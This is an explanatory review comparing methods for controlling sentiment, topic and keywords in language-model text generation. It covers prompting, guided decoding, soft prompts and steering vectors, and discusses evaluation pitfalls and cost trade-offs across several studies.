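Lorandi and Belz searched the literature in September 2023 and found 44 papers with methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten offered code and trained models that anyone could run. They dropped two of these because the topics didn't match. They added two well-known systems from elsewhere and two prompted models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B.

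Every system continued the same openings: 35 short phrases, 5,000 neutral passages from the web, 1,571 story openings and 625 image captions. Each system wrote one text per opening for each requested value, such as one positive and one negative. Lorandi and Belz repeated this with three random seeds. Three classifiers judged each text, and the score is the average share of texts that had the requested attribute. Larger sets of openings counted for more, so the web passages made up 69 per cent of the score.

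The table shows control effectiveness in percent. A system with no control would score about 50 on sentiment and about 25 on topic, because there are four topics.

| System | Control signal | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Learned prefixes | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| DisCup | Soft prompt | 91.5 | – |
| GeDi | Guided decoding | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | Instruction | 90.7 | 55.6 |
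| Llama 2 70B, two examples | Instruction and examples | 82.1 | 51.1 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | Instruction | 79.8 | 45.9 |
| PPLM | Changed activations | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| Falcon 40B, two examples | Instruction and examples | 65.8 | 39.0 |
| BOLT | Logit changes trained for each text | 63.6 | – |
| CAT-PAW | Guided decoding of varying strength | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| DExperts | Guided decoding | 50.4 | – |
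| CTRL | Control codes | – | 40.6 |

Among the four methods that controlled sentiment best, Llama produced the most fluent text, with a perplexity of 47, compared with 75 for Prior CTG, 99 for GeDi and 118 for DisCup.

### Scores that say little about the method

DExperts got the lowest sentiment score, almost certainly because its control was switched off. Lorandi and Belz list its control strength, α, as 0, which leaves the base model unchanged. Liu and colleagues, who developed the method, set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative. In their test on neutral openings, ordinary GPT-2 wrote positive text 50.0 per cent of the time, close to DExperts' 50.4 in the table.

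The systems' topic scores cover different sets of topics. PPLM and CAT-PAW had settings only for science and technology, the easiest of the four topics for every system. CTRL had no code for world news, and its nearest code to sport was "Fitness". Only GeDi, Prior CTG and the prompted models were tested on all four topics with matching labels, so PPLM's score of 72.1 doesn't show that it controls topic better than Llama.

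### Why most scores fell

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with the original reports. Five were lower and three were higher.

| System and attribute | Original score | Score when retested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
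| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

The lower scores are probably due partly to how the texts were judged. Each original report used a single classifier, and averaging over three gives less weight to one that happens to rate a particular system highly. The scoring rule can also matter. Prior CTG's developers seem to have checked only whether a text scored above a threshold for the requested topic. Lorandi and Belz required the requested topic to score higher than the other three, which is stricter because a text about a football club's finances might pass the threshold for both sport and business.

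Stricter judging can't explain why three scores rose. CAT-PAW's topic score probably gained from covering only science.

Lorandi and Belz report a correlation of just 0.31 between the old and new scores and take the discrepancies as evidence that published results may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. Without the DExperts pair, however, the correlation rises to 0.74. Seven pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but the original reports were probably a better guide than a correlation of 0.31 suggests.

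### How much depends on the classifier

GeDi's sentiment score was 97.6 per cent with one classifier, 95 with another and 81 with a third. It ranked first with the first two classifiers but fourth with the third, behind Prior CTG, Llama without examples and DisCup. A majority vote of the three classifiers would also have put GeDi first. The differences among the top four are therefore too small to name a winner.

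On restaurant and shop reviews with known labels, the strictest classifier was right 98 per cent of the time when it labelled a review positive, but it recognised only 73 per cent of the positive reviews. GeDi's negative texts were almost perfect and its positive ones weaker, so this classifier could lower its score more. The scores of Prior CTG and DisCup fell by at most four points with the same classifier, which suggests that many of GeDi's positive texts were only mildly positive.

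This classifier came from the developers of Prior CTG, so it might favour their system. It doesn't seem to have done so, since Prior CTG scored between 92 and 93 per cent with all three classifiers.

### Why two examples made control worse

Adding two examples lowered both prompted models' scores on sentiment and topic. Llama lost about nine points on sentiment and Falcon lost 14. The examples are a likely cause. For the phrases and web passages, both sentiment examples were neutral. The "positive" one was about the Moon's interior cooling and contracting, and the "negative" one was about the size of a sail that a company planned to fly in 2016. A model that infers its task from examples would learn from them that the requested sentiment makes little difference to the text.

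The prompt for stories may have had another fault. As printed, it ends by asking for a continuation of one of the example stories instead of the new opening. Llama's keyword results are consistent with this fault. Without examples, 89.8 per cent of its texts contained at least one required word. With examples, Lorandi and Belz measured 62.5 per cent. That is exactly the rate Llama would have had if it had stayed at 89.8 per cent on the phrases and web passages and scored zero on the stories and captions, which used the story prompt. However, Falcon's printed prompt has the same ending, and its rate rose from 63.6 to 77.1 per cent with examples, so the fault may be only a misprint in the paper.

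Either way, the result shows that poor examples can weaken a clear instruction. It doesn't show what effect two vividly positive and negative examples, or twenty of them, would have had.

### Keywords and combined attributes

In the keyword test, each text had to include four words, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield", whatever the opening was about. C BART, which inserts and replaces tokens until the sentence contains the keywords, included all four every time. Llama and Falcon did so less than 30 per cent of the time, with or without examples. BOLT did so 27 per cent of the time and took almost five minutes per text. C BART's text was less fluent than Llama's, but it had a clear advantage in including the keywords because it was built for hard constraints. That advantage has probably shrunk, since the best models of 2026 can include hundreds of required words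 from an instruction alone.

Lorandi and Belz also asked for a sentiment and a topic together, and counted a text as correct only if it had both. The table shows the results as percentages.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 87.6 | 55.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 77.5 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
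| Falcon 40B, no examples | 67.9 | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| Falcon 40B, two examples | 63.7 | 37.9 | 24.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 12.5 |

Earlier papers usually averaged the separate sentiment and topic scores. That average would be 75 per cent for Prior CTG, although barely half its texts met both requirements. For every system in the table, the last column is close to the product of the other two, so failures on sentiment and topic were nearly independent.

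Multi CTG, which combines learned vectors for several attributes, scored exactly what guessing would give (one in two, one in four and one in eight). Its developers had reported that it works, so it is more likely that the method received no usable control signal in this test than that it has no effect.

### A test in which prompting won

Ashok and Póczos (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*. They compared prompting with guided decoding on the same models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct. Each method continued 50 openings per task (20 for world news), and three paid raters scored each text from 1 to 10. The few-shot prompts contained two examples.

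The guided methods included FUDGE and NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic has the language model write a likely continuation for each candidate token, then scores the result. Ashok and Póczos trained the classifiers on texts that the controlled model had written and an OpenAI model had labeled. This avoids the mismatch that arises when a classifier trained on film reviews has to judge news or conversation.

The table shows how strongly the texts had the requested attribute. In the first two rows, the figures without control are for the base version of Mistral. The last column is for texts the first author wrote.

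| Task | No control | Instruction | Two examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 6.48 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.26 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| World news | 6.79 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalism | 7.08 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Excitement | 6.76 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

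A plain instruction beat both guided methods in every row and came close to the human writer. The margins are small, though, because even uncontrolled text scored around 7. On sensationalism, the instruction beat FUDGE by only 0.02 points.

Two examples seldom improved on the instruction for Mistral, but they raised sentiment scores for Falcon and MPT, two other 7-billion-parameter models. On short ironic stories, they lowered Mistral's score from 7.65 to 7.18, partly because the model kept generating new prompts after finishing its story. The printed few-shot prompts for irony and excitement leave out the word that names the attribute. If the experiment used them as printed, two examples alone conveyed "exciting" as well as the instruction did, but "ironic" much less well.

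When the continuation of a web passage had to have exactly two sentences, guided decoding with NeuroLogic succeeded every time and the instruction 92 per cent of the time. The instruction did better when the continuation had to have one sentence (88 against 50 per cent) or one to five words (72 against 5 per cent). Both did badly at exactly ten words, with success rates of 14 and 9 per cent.

Ashok and Póczos also report that no method produced a text with exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, and that nearly all texts had no pronouns. A checking program that failed to recognise parts of speech would give almost the same figures, so these results are weak evidence about control.

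### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies have only one learned method in common, DExperts, and it had no effect in one of them. Prior CTG and DisCup, which did so well in Lorandi and Belz's test, both use trained vectors. Ashok and Póczos tried prefix-tuning only on sentiment and dropped it because it was resource-intensive and unsuccessful. They also left out GeDi. Their results show that prompting beat several forms of guided decoding, but not how it compares with a good soft prompt.

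The models also differed. Ashok and Póczos used models of the same size for prompting and guided decoding, which makes the comparison of methods fairer. Lorandi and Belz compared prompted models of 40 and 70 billion parameters with learned systems built mostly on GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion. Their results are useful in practice for comparing complete systems, but they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Even so, systems built on GPT-2 matched Llama on sentiment with less than a tenth of the memory.

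Both studies found instructions highly effective for controlling sentiment, with Llama scoring within two points of the best learned systems when given a plain instruction. The studies disagree mainly about topic. Lorandi and Belz asked for a text "with World topic" or similar and judged the output with classifiers trained on AG News, a collection of news articles with the same four labels that GeDi and Prior CTG use. Their prompt didn't explain what "World" meant as a label. Ashok and Póczos used the clearer phrase "about World events" and had people judge the output.

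Classifiers and people also measure different things. A classifier counts a mildly positive text as a full success, while a person might give it 6 out of 10. A method that makes every text slightly positive can therefore do well in a study that uses a classifier and poorly in one that uses human ratings.

### Newer models

Recent comparisons have mostly tested prompts against steering vectors. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on requests at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest request is to be enthusiastic, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is to include the word "hooray". The table shows scores averaged over all levels and three domains (language features, personality and sentiment). Scores run from 0 to 4 and combine how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction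 and how fluent it is. RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Control signal | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Instruction | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Instruction and three examples | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| Difference of averages | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| RePS | 2.56 | 2.18 | 2.22 |

Here examples helped two of the three models. Each example showed a question with one answer that fitted the concept and one that didn't, worded as similarly as possible. Such a pair gives the model far better evidence of the concept than a neutral sentence labelled "positive". The tests used up to 16 examples, and most of the gain on broader requests came from the first few. On exact wording, further examples helped less and sometimes hurt.

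Steering vectors could match or beat prompts on the broadest requests but failed on exact wording. For the narrowest sentiment requests, Gemma scored 2.99 with an instruction, 1.64 with RePS and 0.08 with a difference of averages. A language model did the scoring, so small gaps may not mean much, but the instruction's lead over the other two methods is large.

Steering can give stronger control than prompting when a request goes against a model's habits. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and giving the answer in plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to avoid the box has to overcome that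 habit.

They also found that adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability than adding it at every token. Steering only that token could still affect a final answer that came after long reasoning. Steering every token sometimes gave stronger control, so a user who needs as much control as possible might accept the loss of ability.

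Learned signals still work on models newer than GPT-2. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) trained small sets of added weights on three collections of reviews and summed their outputs. This raised the sentiment control of Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 87 per cent. The score was 95 per cent on openings from reviews, but 81 per cent on other openings and 67 per cent when the opening was a complete image caption. The base model used for comparison had never learned to use the sentiment label, so the result doesn't show that learned signals work better than instructing a tuned model.

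### Choosing by cost and access

Speed, memory use and access can rule out a method however accurate it is. In the twelve-system test, Prior CTG took 0.35 seconds per sentiment text and used 6.6 gigabytes of memory, GeDi took 2.8 seconds and used 9.4 gigabytes, and Llama without examples took 1.9 seconds and used 138 gigabytes. PPLM used only 1.5 gigabytes but took 37 seconds. The times are only roughly comparable, because Llama ran on a faster graphics card and the length limits ranged from 20 tokens to 100 or more.

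The methods also fail in different ways. Heyman and Vandeputte note that an attacker can override a steering prompt by adding text. Steering vectors usually have one fixed strength. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) identifies this as a cause of both too much and too little steering, and sets the strength separately for each input instead.

In the table below, the cost is what each method adds to generating one text, after any training.

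| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Added cost per text | Adjustable strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | None | Text only | A few tokens | Only by rewording | Misses exact counts and some of many rules |
| Examples in the prompt | A handful to thousands | Text only | Grows with the length of the examples | Roughly, by adding examples | The model copies a feature the user didn't intend |
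| Soft prompt or prefix | Dozens to many thousands of texts | Weights for training, model internals for use | Small | Usually fixed by training | Fades in long texts and rarely transfers to another model |
| Guided decoding | Usually hundreds of labelled texts or more | Token probabilities | Extra computation at every token | Yes, for each request | Repeats the discriminator's mistakes, and loses fluency when strong |
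| Best-of-n selection | Enough to train a discriminator | Text only | About n times the generation | Yes, by changing n | Picks texts that fool the discriminator |
| Control code | Labels throughout the training text | Control of training | One or a few tokens | Only if the labels include grades | Brings unrequested features of the source, and new attributes need retraining |
| Steering vector | A few dozen contrasting texts or more | Activations | Very small | Yes, continuously | Too strong or too weak, and poor at exact wording |
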